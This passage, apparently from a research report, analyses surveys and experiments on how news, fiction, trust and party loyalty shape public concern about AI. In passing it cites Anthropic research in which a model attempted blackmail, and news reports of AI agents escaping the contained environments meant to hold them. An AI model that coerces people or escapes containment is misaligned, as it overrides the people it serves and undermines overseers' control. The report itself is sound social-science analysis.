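In Annenberg's surveys, views of AI did not worsen as opposition to data centres rose, as they should have if anger about a local data centre turned people against AI in general. The share expecting AI to harm the country went from 42% to 39%, a change that could be chance. Among the 1,241 people who answered both times, the share fell by 1.4 points, with a confidence interval from a fall of 5.1 to a rise of 2.3. Opposition to data centres rose by 12.5 points, so even if the share had risen by 2.3, on balance no more than about one in five of the people who turned against data centres could also have turned negative about AI, unless something else was improving views of AI at the same time. Among people over 65, whose opposition rose most, the share with a negative outlook on AI went from 32% to 30%.

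Four months is a short time for a grievance to spread, and Annenberg's question about the country's next ten years would miss someone who now distrusts AI companies more but still expects the technology to do about as much good as harm. It also matters what counts as a belief about AI risk. A rural pensioner who thinks AI will push up her electricity bill does expect everyday harm from AI, but the surveys don't show people like her going on to worry more about AI in other ways.

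People's views of AI may shape their views of data centres, rather than the other way round. *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026), from the University of Virginia's National Security Institute, describes an experiment that compared attitudes to data centres, distribution warehouses, nuclear power plants and landfills. The institute concludes that people weigh the pros and cons of the other three facilities, but treat a data centre as a chance to judge the AI industry as a whole. It wants more data centres built for national security reasons, but that gives it no obvious motive to find this result.

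When Gallup asked opponents of data centres for their reasons, half mentioned the use of resources such as water and energy, and about one in five mentioned the local quality of life. Concerns about AI itself accounted for only part of the remaining answers. But people may not realise how much their dislike of the industry affects their view of the water supply, which is the sort of influence Nisbett and Wilson thought people would miss. Heavy users of AI provide stronger evidence against the idea that people oppose data centres mostly because of their views on AI. They are about half as likely as non-users to expect AI to harm the country, but nearly as likely to oppose a data centre (60% against 64%). They could still like the chatbot and resent the company behind it.

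General attitudes to AI can't explain the surge in opposition either, because they didn't change during it. Electricity prices are a more plausible explanation. Heatmap reports that more than half of its respondents held data centres largely responsible for rising prices. Protests, news coverage and politicians taking sides could also have contributed.

Researchers could properly test whether local grievances spread by surveying rural residents before a company announces a data centre project and again a year or two later, along with residents of similar counties with no project. The polls described here are all American, and comparable ones from other countries seem to be scarce. Initial attitudes would often differ in a poorer country, where a village with an unreliable power supply might expect a data centre to compete for electricity or to prompt improvements to the grid.

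## Testing whether news and fiction change concern

Most Americans don't live near a data centre, yet most oppose having one in their area. Almost nobody has seen an AI system escape its makers' control. People's beliefs about such things must come second-hand, and news and fiction are obvious sources. To prove that stories change beliefs, researchers need to record what the stories contain and measure how they affect what people believe. They have counted and categorised many stories but tested the effects on far fewer readers.

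### How a story could change a belief

Agenda-setting, which Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw described in 1972, works through repetition. Suppose newspapers in a farming state start running a story about AI and layoffs every week. AI comes to mind more easily because readers see it more often, so more of them name it when a pollster asks for the country's biggest problems. Reporters don't have to argue that AI is bad, as long as readers take the amount of coverage as a sign of how much the subject matters.

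Framing works through what a story emphasises. One newspaper might report that an insurance firm cut 200 clerks to keep up with competitors, while another describes a clerk who lost her job in the same cuts and can no longer pay her rent. Someone who read about the clerk may think of her when a pollster asks whether AI does more harm than good. *AI as We Describe It* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats both mechanisms as levels of agenda-setting, in which coverage influences which issues people notice and then which features of those issues they notice.

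More coverage can make people both more worried and more excited about AI, so it doesn't have to shift overall opinion in either direction. In the March 2026 Quinnipiac University Poll, 50% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned about it, compared with 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything. But the first group was also more likely to be at least somewhat excited (44% to 12%). Biały and colleagues describe a 2024 American survey that linked following AI news to both trust and fear. Neither survey shows that news caused these feelings, since people who already care about AI probably read more about it.

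### Which harms the news reports

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) gives the widest count of harms. The researchers searched a database of online news for English-language articles from January 2022 to October 2024 that mentioned any of 41 terms, such as "ChatGPT" or "facial recognition". They kept only national outlets with a rating for political bias. Paywalls and missing pages blocked about three-quarters of the downloads, so their sample of 42,853 articles from 27 countries leans towards free websites. GPT-4o, a language model made by OpenAI, found negative effects of AI in 16,312 of the articles and sorted them into categories.

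Of those 16,312 articles, 50.6% reported a harm to society, a category that includes job losses, financial instability, deception and election lies. Another category, harm to people's legal rights, appeared in 32.9%, mostly as discrimination or loss of privacy. Existential threats, such as losing control of AI or the end of humanity, appeared in 7.2%, and environmental harm in 1.9%. These percentages leave out articles that reported no harm, and fewer than 3% of all articles in the sample mentioned an existential threat.

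Coverage can also alarm readers without mentioning extinction. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) cites a study that found news often portrays AI as opaque, autonomous and beyond human control. An article about hiring software could give that impression, even though Allaham and colleagues would have counted it under discrimination.

Their sorting was also rough. Two of the researchers categorised 1,060 harms by hand, and the model chose the same category for 64% of them. The researchers therefore reported only the six of their 12 categories in which the model found at least 70% of the cases. One of the dropped categories covers invented facts and other bad information, the main reason people gave Civiqs for considering AI unsafe. The published instructions to the model define "existential threats" as unequal access to AI, apparently a copying error.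 The model still recognised 95% of the existential threats that the researchers had marked, but a quarter of the harms it put in that category didn't belong there, so 7.2% is probably slightly too high.

The ranking of harms hardly varies by region. Societal harms came first in every region, from 43.0% of articles in the Middle East to 55.6% in Africa, and harms to legal rights came second. Existential threats were most common in Europe and the Middle East, at 9.0%, and least common in Africa. If this sample is representative, a Nigerian who reads the news in English sees slightly more about societal harms and less about extinction than a reader in London.

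The sample includes few articles from poorer countries. Only 1,693 of the articles (4%) came from Africa. Kenya contributed 235 over almost three years, compared with 18,399 from the United States. Israel supplied 92% of the Middle Eastern articles, and Latin America supplied none. Allaham and colleagues suggest that shared news values or the technology industry's influence may make coverage similar everywhere. English-language outlets may also resemble each other more than they resemble the Swahili or Hindi press, which this study could not include.

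Other researchers have found larger differences between countries by looking at topics rather than harms. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), a Swedish study, cites work in which Indian coverage focused on companies developing technology, while British and Australian coverage gave more attention to regulation and security. This difference can't fully explain the low concern that Pew found in India, because 35% of Indians in that survey had never heard of AI, so business reporting in English can't have shaped their views of it.

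### Political leaning and social media

Allaham and colleagues found that outlets on the political left and right reported more harms than those rated least biased. Existential threats appeared in 9.1% of articles from right-leaning outlets and 6.8% from left-leaning ones, while environmental harm appeared in 0.7% and 2.4%, respectively. These gaps are small, and some of the more striking regional figures depend on very few articles. In Oceania, 23.1% of articles from right-leaning outlets covered existential threats and 61.5% covered societal harms, the percentages that three and eight articles out of 13 would give.

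Zhou and colleagues compared how news articles, research press releases, YouTube, TikTok and Reddit described language models in health. They collected 62,783 English-language items from the two years after ChatGPT's release and kept the 21,773 relevant ones. The tone was generally positive and became more positive over time. Most items described single cases rather than wider consequences, and those that mentioned risks mostly warned about inaccurate information. TikTok and Reddit posts were the least likely to mention risks and focused more on mental health and on what users could gain from the technology.

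The difference between channels matters for poorer people if they depend on social media for information about AI, as many South Africans say they do. A South African who learns about health chatbots from TikTok may rarely see a warning, while one who reads newspapers sees more. But Zhou and colleagues studied posts in English and did not measure who watched them, so their findings are only a rough guide to what South Africans see.

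Americans are less negative about AI in health care than about AI in other areas. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 45% expected AI to do more harm than good in health care and 43% expected more good than harm. For education, 64% expected more harm and 27% more good. Favourable coverage could have caused this difference, or AI may be more obviously useful for reading scans than for writing essays, in which case reporters and the public would have reached the same view separately.

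### News beside polls

If news coverage determined what people worry about, the most reported harms would also be the most feared. The table compares the news ranking with answers from two American surveys. The Annenberg column gives the lowest and highest figures among non-users, light users and heavy users of AI.

| Harm | Share of articles reporting harm, 2022–2024 (Allaham and colleagues) | Main reason given by people who rate AI's risks high (Pew, 2025) | Expect a negative effect over ten years (Annenberg, summer 2026) |
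|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs and the economy | 25.3% | 9% | 57–59% |
| Deception or false information | 18.5% | 18% | 49–57% |
| Weaker human abilities and connections | 14.2% | 27% | 31–49% |
| Privacy | 13.6% | Not a common answer | 68–69% |
| Existential threats or loss of control | 7.2% | 17% | Not asked |
| Environment | 1.9% | Not a common answer | 46–54% |

The risks that get the most news coverage don't match well with the ones that most concern the public. Pew's respondents most often wrote about the loss of human abilities, which appeared in only one in seven of the articles. Privacy got about half as much coverage as the economy but worried more of Annenberg's respondents. The clearest mismatch is on the environment, which journalists almost ignored but about half of Americans expected AI to damage. The news sample ends in October 2024, before most of the news about local data centres,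 so timing may explain part of that gap.

Even if news coverage and public concern rose and fell together, that wouldn't show that coverage causes concern. Editors choose stories they think will interest readers, and a wave of layoffs would increase both worry and coverage. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) cites a study in which the launch of ChatGPT increased the amount of AI coverage and made it more negative. Regional newspapers accounted for much of the change. This fits the jump in American concern after 2022, but that jump has other possible causes.

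### Headlines about extinction

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested a common complaint that talk of human extinction draws attention away from harms AI already causes. In 2024 they ran three survey experiments with 10,800 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. The first and third experiments used only Americans, and half of the second sample was British.

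Each participant saw five headlines with short introductions about AI's threat to humanity, its immediate harms or its benefits, except for a control group, which saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* to keep the writing style consistent. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes and, in the later experiments, how likely these were and how much they would matter.

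The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of how capable AI is of causing a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a scale from 1 to 5 in the first experiment, and by 0.25 in the third. A rise of 0.25 is equivalent to a quarter of readers moving up one step and the rest not changing their rating. On a ten-point version of the question, the effect was smaller relative to the length of the scale, and it could have been due to chance after the researchers adjusted for the number of tests they had run.

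The results on immediate harms were mixed. In the first experiment, people who had read about extinction also rated AI as 0.18 points more capable of causing immediate harm. In the second, they rated the impact of such harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which would fit the complaint about distraction and narrowly missed statistical significance. That drop did not appear in the third experiment. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that there is no consistent evidence of distraction, which is fair, although someone who saw only the second experiment might have concluded the opposite. In every group of the third experiment, people rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

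An experiment like this can't test every way extinction stories might distract people from immediate harms, because everyone in it had to answer questions about those harms and so was reminded of them. Outside an experiment, a front page about extinction may replace one about faulty welfare software, and readers then don't see the story about the software. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) says the result weighs against distraction in individuals but leaves open whether such stories affect funding and regulators' attention.

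Raising people's estimates of a risk may also do little to make them act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), most of whom work in public communication, argue that campaigns about extinction have not mobilised the public for long, and that more immediate harms such as unemployment, damaged relationships and poor mental health raise concern more. This is plausible, since only about 2% of voters in The Argument's poll both expected extinction and named AI as a top issue.

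### Human-sounding words and alarming content

Many critics object to articles that say AI "thinks" or "decides", because such words may make readers overestimate it. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* with 815 Americans who had no background in computer science. Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages of articles. Some read about language models and others about the systems that recommend films and products. Each set of articles came in two versions with the same content but different wording. For example, in describing what nobody understands about models, one version used the phrase how they "think" and the other "the mechanisms behind them".

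The wording made little or no difference. Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors, which compare how probable the data would be with and without an effect of wording. With both technologies combined, the data favoured no effect on 12 of the 13 measures and were inconclusive on the other. On whether AI is good or bad for society, the data were about eight times as probable if the wording had no effect as if it had one. The study tested only one reading session, so years of such wording could still matter.

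Another 97 participants read a packet that Hou and colleagues called "Doomsday", which contained extracts from a paper on catastrophic risks, a newspaper article about the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's warnings, and research by the AI company Anthropic in which a model attempted blackmail. Their average rating of AI's effect on society fell by 0.40 points on a five-point scale, while the average among people who read the neutral articles rose by about 0.10. Hou and colleagues analysed only the change within the Doomsday group, but they assigned the packets at random, so comparing the groups is reasonable. The difference between them is about 0.5 points, or one-eighth of the scale's range.

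The Doomsday packet seems to have raised fear of losing control of AI by roughly 0.4 points compared with the other packets. Agreement that humans might lose control still fell slightly after people read it, from 3.21 to 3.07, but the questions after the reading were different and more extreme, asking for example whether humans might one day be unable to turn AI systems off. Agreement fell in every group, and it fell more among people who had read neutral articles, by about 0.55 points on average. Compared with the articles about language models alone, the Doomsday packet raised fear by only about 0.2 points.

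Experiments on narrower subjects also report framing effects. Biały and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment in which presenting AI as technological progress increased support for related policies, while presenting it as a risk reduced support. *Media Framing Moderates Risk-Benefit Perceptions and Value Tradeoffs in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) reports that readers rated positive and negative articles about factory robots very differently. It concludes from this that the framing shaped participants' views, but the ratings only show that readers noticed the articles' slant, which they could do without changing their minds about the robots.

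### An audience at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the largest shift in the research, among surveyed attendees of a public talk at Harvard University on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, who runs a research institute that warns about advanced AI, spoke for 13 minutes about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin then put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. The surveyed attendees' median estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction or something similarly severe rose from 50% before the event to 70% after it.

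The median rose by 20 points, but the mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people who completed both surveys, 29 raised their estimate, six lowered it, and 54 (61%) gave the same answer both times. People chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60%, and Kestin and Soares reported the midpoint of each, so a few people moving from one range to the next were enough to raise the median by 20 points.

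The audience was also unusually concerned before the talk, when 93% agreed that preventing extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll that used the same wording. About half of the roughly 180 people present completed both surveys, and people who left early or were unimpressed may have skipped the second. The question included the assumption that AI companies would face little outside interference, which probably raised the estimates.

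Without a control group, Kestin and Soares can't tell how much of the change came from Soares's arguments and how much came from answering the same question twice or wanting to agree with a speaker who had just argued his case for an hour. Some of the change is probably real, because little else could have altered people's views in such a short time. The survey does not show whether the change lasted.

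People who knew little about the subject changed their estimates most. Nine of the 15 who had heard a little about such arguments raised their estimates and none lowered them, while none of the ten self-described experts raised theirs. This is weak evidence that rural and poor people would also be easy to persuade, though most of them probably know as little as those 15 did. All 15 had chosen to spend an evening hearing about the end of humanity, and nine people are too few to predict how millions would respond.

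### Readers whom the experiments missed

Hoes and Gilardi, Hou and colleagues, and Kestin and Soares surveyed almost nobody outside the United States and Britain. Hoes and Gilardi balanced their samples for gender and political ideology, but not for income or location. In the study by Hou and colleagues, the median age was 37, only 25 of the 815 participants were retired, and 89% had used a chatbot. Hou and colleagues also excluded people who failed a reading test on the articles, which was sensible for a test of wording but removed some people who find long texts hard.

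These gaps could make the effects look too large or too small. Someone in rural Kenya who has never heard of AI has no settled opinion about it, so the first story she hears could have a strong effect. It could also mean nothing to her if she can't connect a chatbot with anything in her life. Hoes and Gilardi tested headlines written like those of an American newspaper, but she might hear about AI from a radio presenter speaking her own language. In a fair test, researchers would play that kind of bulletin to randomly chosen villagers and question them again weeks later.

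### Films and television

People blame fear of AI on science fiction more than on anything else, but this explanation is among the least tested. *Expert views about missing AI narratives* reports interviews in which experts complained that Hollywood had distorted public ideas of AI, for instance through Pinocchio-like stories about machines such as the android Data in *Star Trek*. The experts thought that such stories polarise opinion and distract from what the technology can do. These are opinions about audiences, and the interviews didn't include any viewers.

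Some Americans picture a robot when they hear "AI" or mention *Terminator* when they explain their worries. Such answers can't show that films caused the worry, because people who already distrust machines may enjoy films about machines that revolt.

*2001: A Space Odyssey* came out in 1968 and *The Terminator* in 1984, so neither can account for a jump in concern between 2022 and 2023. Old films could still affect how people understand new events. After reading a report about software escaping a test, someone who has seen *The Terminator* might imagine a war, while someone who has never seen such a film might imagine a computer virus. Researchers could test this by showing people either a robot film or an unrelated one, waiting a week, and then giving everyone the same news report. If films influence how people interpret news, the report should cause more worry among those who saw the robot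 film.

### The warnings of September 2026

News in 2026 provided a rough test outside the laboratory. By early September, headlines about AI agents "going rogue" had been appearing for months. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) describes three major incidents in which agents got out of the closed software environments meant to contain them, but calls "rogue" a misleading human term that suits clickbait. On 23 September, the Associated Press's *Worries About an AI Internet Takeover Gain New Urgency Among Doomsday Scenarios* (2026) reported that researchers increasingly thought AI could break away and pursue its own aims. A week later, the Quinnipiac University Poll published a survey whose first sentence referred to these warnings.

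Its measure of everyday harm had hardly moved, with 53% of Americans expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, compared with 55% in March. The margin of error on that change is about five points, so the true change could be anything from a fall of seven points to a rise of three. The warnings may have had a small effect, but they clearly didn't produce a surge in expected harm.

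The question can detect bigger changes. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of people expecting more harm than good from AI rose from 44% to 55%. In the same period, the share expecting AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% to 70%, and the share of workers worried that AI would make their jobs obsolete rose from 21% to 30%. Expectations of everyday harm therefore rose along with fears about work, not after a wave of stories about AI escaping human control.

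The warnings may still have had an effect, since a person can believe that AI agents are dangerous and still expect a chatbot to help with her shopping list. The poll results are consistent with Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, in which extinction headlines raised fears of catastrophe without consistently changing views of immediate harms. The September poll asked about autonomous agents and human survival, and 73% were concerned about survival. Quinnipiac's March release reports no such questions, so the polls can't show whether that share had risen since spring. Other events between the polls could also have raised or lowered expectations of everyday harm. A better test would ask the survival question every month and compare people who had followed the warnings with people who had missed them.

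## Testing whether trust and party loyalty change concern

Very few people who read the September warnings about AI agents could check them. A farmer in Iowa or a shopkeeper in Jakarta can't inspect an AI system, but both have opinions about their government, large companies and the politicians they vote for. When a pollster asks about AI, they may rely on those opinions, either by judging the people who control the technology instead of the technology or by adopting the view of a leader they support.

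*Who Gets to Come In?* (2025), a study of American views on immigration, summarises earlier research on such signals from leaders, known as party cues. People tend to follow these cues most when an issue is complex, when they know little about it, and when the leader seems to share their beliefs. AI is complex and few people know much about it, so cues should have a strong effect, especially on those who have heard least about it.

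The best evidence that trust affects concern would be worry that changes with who is in charge of AI while the technology stays the same. A correlation between trust and optimism is weaker evidence, because some people trust all institutions and welcome all new technology without one attitude causing the other. Evidence that people follow their party would be stronger if those who know their leader's position moved furthest towards it, and weaker if supporters kept a view that their leader rejects.

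### Trust and nervousness in 30 countries

In spring 2025, Ipsos (2025) asked 23,216 people online in 30 countries whether they trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly. The table shows their answers alongside Ipsos's figures for nervousness and excitement in the countries with the highest and lowest trust, and in two others that don't fit the expected pattern.

| Country | Trust own government on AI | Nervous | Excited |
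|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 81% | 58% | 67% |
| Indonesia | 76% | 43% | 80% |
| Malaysia | 73% | 55% | 77% |
| Thailand | 70% | 58% | 79% |
| India | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| 30-country average | 54% | 53% | 52% |
| South Korea | 46% | 40% | 69% |
| Hungary | 33% | 55% | 44% |
| Japan | 32% | 29% | 46% |
| United States | 31% | 64% | 38% |

Ipsos suggests that low trust could account for some of the nervousness in the United States. But Japanese people trust their government no more than Americans do, and they are the least nervous. Across the 30 countries, the correlation between trust and nervousness is about zero, or about −0.15 without Japan. Trust correlates much more strongly with excitement, at about 0.7. So people in high-trust countries expect more from AI, but they don't seem to fear it less.

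The wording of Pew's question affects how to interpret the correlation of −0.5 between trust and concern across its 25 countries. Pew asked people to weigh concern against excitement, so a country where many people are excited will look less concerned even if its people are as nervous as people elsewhere.

Trust is also hard to measure. Pew and Ipsos both asked about it in 21 countries in the first half of 2025, and the correlation between their results is only about 0.3. In Argentina, 61% trusted the government in the Ipsos survey, while 33% trusted their country in Pew's. In Canada, the figures were 40% for Ipsos and 64% for Pew. The two questions differ, since a Canadian can distrust the current ministers but trust the country's courts and regulators. The Argentine gap may come more from the samples, because Pew interviewed people at home and Ipsos reached only those online. Either way,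 a claim that people fear AI in countries with low trust depends on which pollster measured the trust.

### Southeast Asia

The four countries with the highest trust in the Ipsos survey are all in Southeast Asia, and excitement there is far above average. Wealth can't explain the similarity, because Singapore is one of the world's richest countries and Indonesia is middle-income.

Among the other 26 countries, each extra ten points of trust goes with about six extra points of excitement. As a rough test, applying that rate to Singapore's level of trust gives a prediction that 66% of Singaporeans are excited, and the actual figure is 67%. A prediction based on Singapore's wealth would be much less accurate, because the average for the other high-income countries is 43%.

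In Indonesia, Malaysia and Thailand, trust predicts excitement about AI no better than wealth does. Based on trust, between 60% and 63% of people would be excited, and the average for other middle-income countries is about 60%, but the actual figures are between 77% and 80%. Something else must make people there more excited, possibly economic optimism, which Ipsos links to excitement.

Trust also doesn't predict less nervousness in Southeast Asia, though headlines about the region's optimism usually leave this out. Singaporeans, Malaysians and Thais are slightly more nervous than the average for all 30 countries, and only Indonesians are clearly less nervous.

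### Answers where criticism is risky

This analysis assumes that people told Ipsos the truth about whether they trust their government. Where people can lose their jobs or worse for criticising the authorities, they have good reason to say they trust the government. If a quarter of the Singaporeans who expressed trust did so only out of caution, real trust would be about 61%, the same as in Poland. That level would predict excitement of about 55%, so trust would no longer explain Singapore's result.

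The surveys offer some evidence about whether fear or politeness inflated reported trust, but none of it is decisive. Cautious people could avoid the question by giving no opinion, but only 5% of Singaporeans did so, compared with 9% on average. Indonesians gave almost the same answer to Pew's interviewers in their homes (74%) as to Ipsos online (76%), so the interviewer's presence doesn't seem to have inflated their trust. In India the figure was 89% in person and 65% online, but this gap may not reflect politeness or fear, because the gap between telephone and online answers in Canada is just as large.

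Researchers can measure trust better with a list experiment than with a direct question. Half the respondents see three harmless statements and say how many they agree with, but not which ones. The other half see the same three plus "I trust the government to regulate AI". If the first group agrees with 1.4 statements on average and the second with 1.9, about 50% of people trust the government to regulate AI, and no individual has revealed an opinion. If 80% had expressed trust when asked directly, about 30 points of that would come from people being cautious about answering openly.

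Even sincere trust may mean different things in different places. Someone used to officials who never explain their decisions may expect little explanation about AI and be satisfied with a regulator that a Dane would find secretive.

### Whom people have in mind

People's trust in a foreign power to regulate AI seems mostly to reflect their opinion of that power. Pew Research Center found that medians of 53% trusted the European Union to regulate AI, 37% the United States and 27% China. In Turkey, 57% of people with a favourable view of the United States trusted it on AI, against 12% of those with an unfavourable view. Trust also varies with domestic politics. Among Germans, 43% of those who favoured the far-right party Alternative for Germany trusted the EU on AI, compared with 78% of those who did not. In Australia, 53% of people on the right and 15% on the left trusted the United States.

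Many of the leading AI companies are American, so if people judge AI by who controls it, trust in the United States should matter a lot. Pew's figures fit that. Across the 24 countries surveyed outside the United States, concern about AI is lower where more people trust the United States (a correlation of about −0.6), and it is only weakly linked to trust in the EU (about −0.25) or China (about −0.15). But with so few countries, chance could account for much of the difference between these correlations.

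Pew's data on individuals give weaker support to the trust explanation. In 19 countries, people who were mainly excited about AI trusted their own country on AI more than people who were mainly concerned. In Greece, 51% of the mainly excited did so, compared with 16% of the mainly concerned. But mainly excited Greeks also had more trust in the EU (62% against 30%), and mainly excited Brazilians had more trust in the United States (58% against 30%). General optimism may therefore explain both their trust and their excitement about AI.

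This comparison did not include the United States. The five countries where Pew found no significant gap were India, Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and Turkey. So the link between trust and excitement is missing, or too small to detect, in every African country Pew surveyed. Many people there had barely heard of AI and may have answered the two questions without connecting them.

Several other studies disagree about how far trust carries over from institutions to AI. Biały and colleagues cite a Thai study in which trust in the government's use of AI depended largely on trust in the government, and people knew exactly who controlled the system. Trust carried over less in Denmark, where the institution and the AI were less closely connected. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026) reports that 72% of Danes trust the news in their country but only 32% trust ChatGPT,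 which an American company makes. It also describes the large Melbourne and KPMG survey, in which confidence in AI's developers and in the rules for AI was the strongest predictor of trust in AI. This result is less impressive than it sounds, because confidence in the people who make AI and the rules that govern it is most of what "trusting AI" means.

*Conditional Values* (2026) offers a rival explanation. In World Values Survey data from 24 countries, general optimism about science and technology was the strongest predictor of whether people thought AI was good or bad for humanity, and it predicted their views in more countries than trust did. The Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* reports that people trust chatbots more than their own elected representatives. If so, losing faith in politicians could make AI more attractive. The project calls its participants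 "the global public", but it surveyed only about 4,000 people.

Trust in AI, trust in companies and trust in governments are separate attitudes. *Public Opinion and the Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a nationally representative American survey from 2023. A correlation of 0.90 or more between trust in government and trust in the industry would have meant that they were one attitude, but the two were distinct. A headline about "trust in AI" may therefore refer to any of the three.

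### The American reversal

In most of the countries Pew surveyed, supporters of the governing party trust their country to regulate AI more than other people do. The United States shows what happens to that trust when the government changes.

Rutgers' National AI Opinion Monitor asked people whether they were confident that AI would act in the public interest. In late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans were confident. By summer 2026, after Donald Trump had replaced Joe Biden as president, 44% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans were. Overall confidence was still 46%, so the reversal was visible only in the results by party.

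Pew Research Center found a matching shift on a different question. The share of Democrats with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI rose from 54% in 2024 to 74% in February 2026, while the same share among Republicans fell from 70% to 61%.

Pew has the stronger sample. The Rutgers respondents were online volunteers, so the 46% could be too high. But a flaw in the sample could create the reversal only by lowering the figure for Democrats and raising it for Republicans by about the same amount, which is hard to imagine.

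The Rutgers team's question was more revealing than Pew's. Pew asked about the government, and a Democrat could lose confidence in Trump's government without changing her mind about AI. The Monitor asked about AI itself, although "the public interest" may still have made people think of whoever directs it. Pew also found that in 2024 the parties barely differed in their confidence that companies would develop AI responsibly, but in 2026, 65% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans lacked that confidence. The election didn't change who runs these companies, but some of their leaders have appeared in public with Trump, and Democrats may have come to see them as his allies.

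Neither set of figures comes from surveying the same people twice, so some of the change could come from people switching parties. But if nobody had changed their view of AI, the figure for Democrats could have fallen from 56% to 44% only if more than a fifth of them had left the party between the surveys, all of them confident about AI. Party switching can't have happened on anything like that scale, so most of the shift must come from people who changed their minds about AI while keeping their party.

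### What party loyalty has not changed

Republicans became more confident in AI, but most still wanted it regulated. In the Rutgers survey, 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanted strict regulation. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from a polling project that advises progressives, found in October that 74% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans wanted more regulation. Among all Americans, 66% did, up six points from December 2025. According to Stanford HAI, 45% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans in the spring 2025 CHIP50 survey expected federal rules not to go far enough.

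*Trump and AI* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely voters in September 2026, tests the cue explanation more directly. Asked what they prioritise on AI, 73% of Republicans chose safety and 18% innovation. Asked what Trump prioritises, 42% of Republicans said innovation, 28% said safety and 30% weren't sure. At least 24% of Republicans therefore thought Trump prioritised innovation but didn't choose it themselves, even if all 18% who chose innovation thought he did too.

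The same poll suggests that Trump's views carry less weight here than one might expect because many Republicans haven't noticed them. While 77% of Republicans approved of how he was doing his job, only 40% approved of his handling of AI, and 42% had no opinion on it. Neither party had a clear advantage on the issue that month, either. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) described a New York Times/Siena poll in which slightly more voters trusted Republicans than Democrats to handle AI. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* found a significant Democratic advantage.

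Party loyalty may matter more when people have to weigh AI safety against something else they want. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) cites a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. They were split on whether to slow down if that meant falling behind other countries, and Trump's voters were particularly likely to want to keep the lead over China. A Republican who has heard the argument about China could accept the danger and still oppose a slowdown. A poll that asked only about the danger would make the parties look more alike than they are.

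The parties do differ in how grave they think the danger is. The table sets the main figures side by side.

| Question | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's risks are very serious (YouGov, September 2026) | 53% | 29% | 24 |
| Confident that AI will act in the public interest (Rutgers, summer 2026) | 44% | 56% | 12 |
| Not confident in government regulation (Pew, February 2026) | 74% | 61% | 13 |
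| Not confident in companies (Pew, February 2026) | 65% | 53% | 12 |
| Want more regulation (Navigator Research, October 2026) | 74% | 61% | 13 |
| More concerned than excited (Pew, June 2026) | 56% | 49% | 7 |
| Want strict regulation (Rutgers, summer 2026) | 62% | 57% | 5 |

The parties differ most on the most strongly worded answer. Many Republicans who wouldn't call the risks "very serious" may well have chosen something milder, so the parties seem to differ more in how intensely they worry than in whether they worry. YouGov's figure comes from a single point in time, so we would need answers to the same question from 2024 to tell whether this gap opened with the change of president. It would also help to show randomly chosen people the same warning about AI with Trump's name, a leading Democrat's name or no name on it.

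### Rural voters and local leaders

Party loyalty poorly explains what rural Americans think of AI. They lean Republican, and Republicans are now more confident in AI than Democrats. Suppose that 60% of rural partisans and 35% of urban partisans are Republicans. Based on the Rutgers figures, party alone would make about 51% of the rural group and 48% of the urban group confident in AI. Yet Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) reports that 48% of rural Americans do not trust AI at all, roughly double the urban share.

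Age doesn't account for much of that gap either. Distrust was also 48% among people aged 65 and over, and about half that among Millennials. Even if rural areas had 15 points more older people in place of younger ones, their distrust would be only about four points higher. Using AI less, having different jobs and not having familiar people to vouch for it could all contribute to the gap.

Morning Consult also asked whom Americans trust to use AI responsibly. People who trusted themselves outnumbered those who didn't by 16 points. Net trust was also positive for family members (7 points) and friends (5), but negative for everyone else on the list, including AI companies (−14), large technology companies (−18) and news organisations (−22). The federal government scored lower than the AI companies. The question was about using AI, not explaining it, but the results suggest that people could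 give more weight to a relative's opinion of AI than to a federal official's.

Local politicians are closer to residents than a senator is, but not as close as a cousin. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reports surveys of local policymakers from 2022 and 2023, before and after ChatGPT's release. About half of them felt inadequately informed about AI. Support for regulating it rose significantly between the surveys, and by 2023 a majority of Republican officials supported government regulation, though a smaller share than among Democrats. A resident who took her cue from a county official in those years would often have been following someone who felt no better equipped to judge AI than she did. These views are three years old, and many of the officials have since had to decide whether to allow a data centre.

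A pastor, a union representative, the head of a farmers' association or a village chief could have more influence than any of these officials, particularly where few people follow national politics. This fits with the Ghanaian farmers' reports that they trusted AI advice more when an agricultural officer had checked it, though the farmers were describing their own reasons. Researchers could test the idea by randomly choosing some congregations or farmers' groups to discuss AI with their leader, then comparing their members' worries a few months later with those of groups that hadn't yet had the discussion.

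## Comparing the public with AI experts

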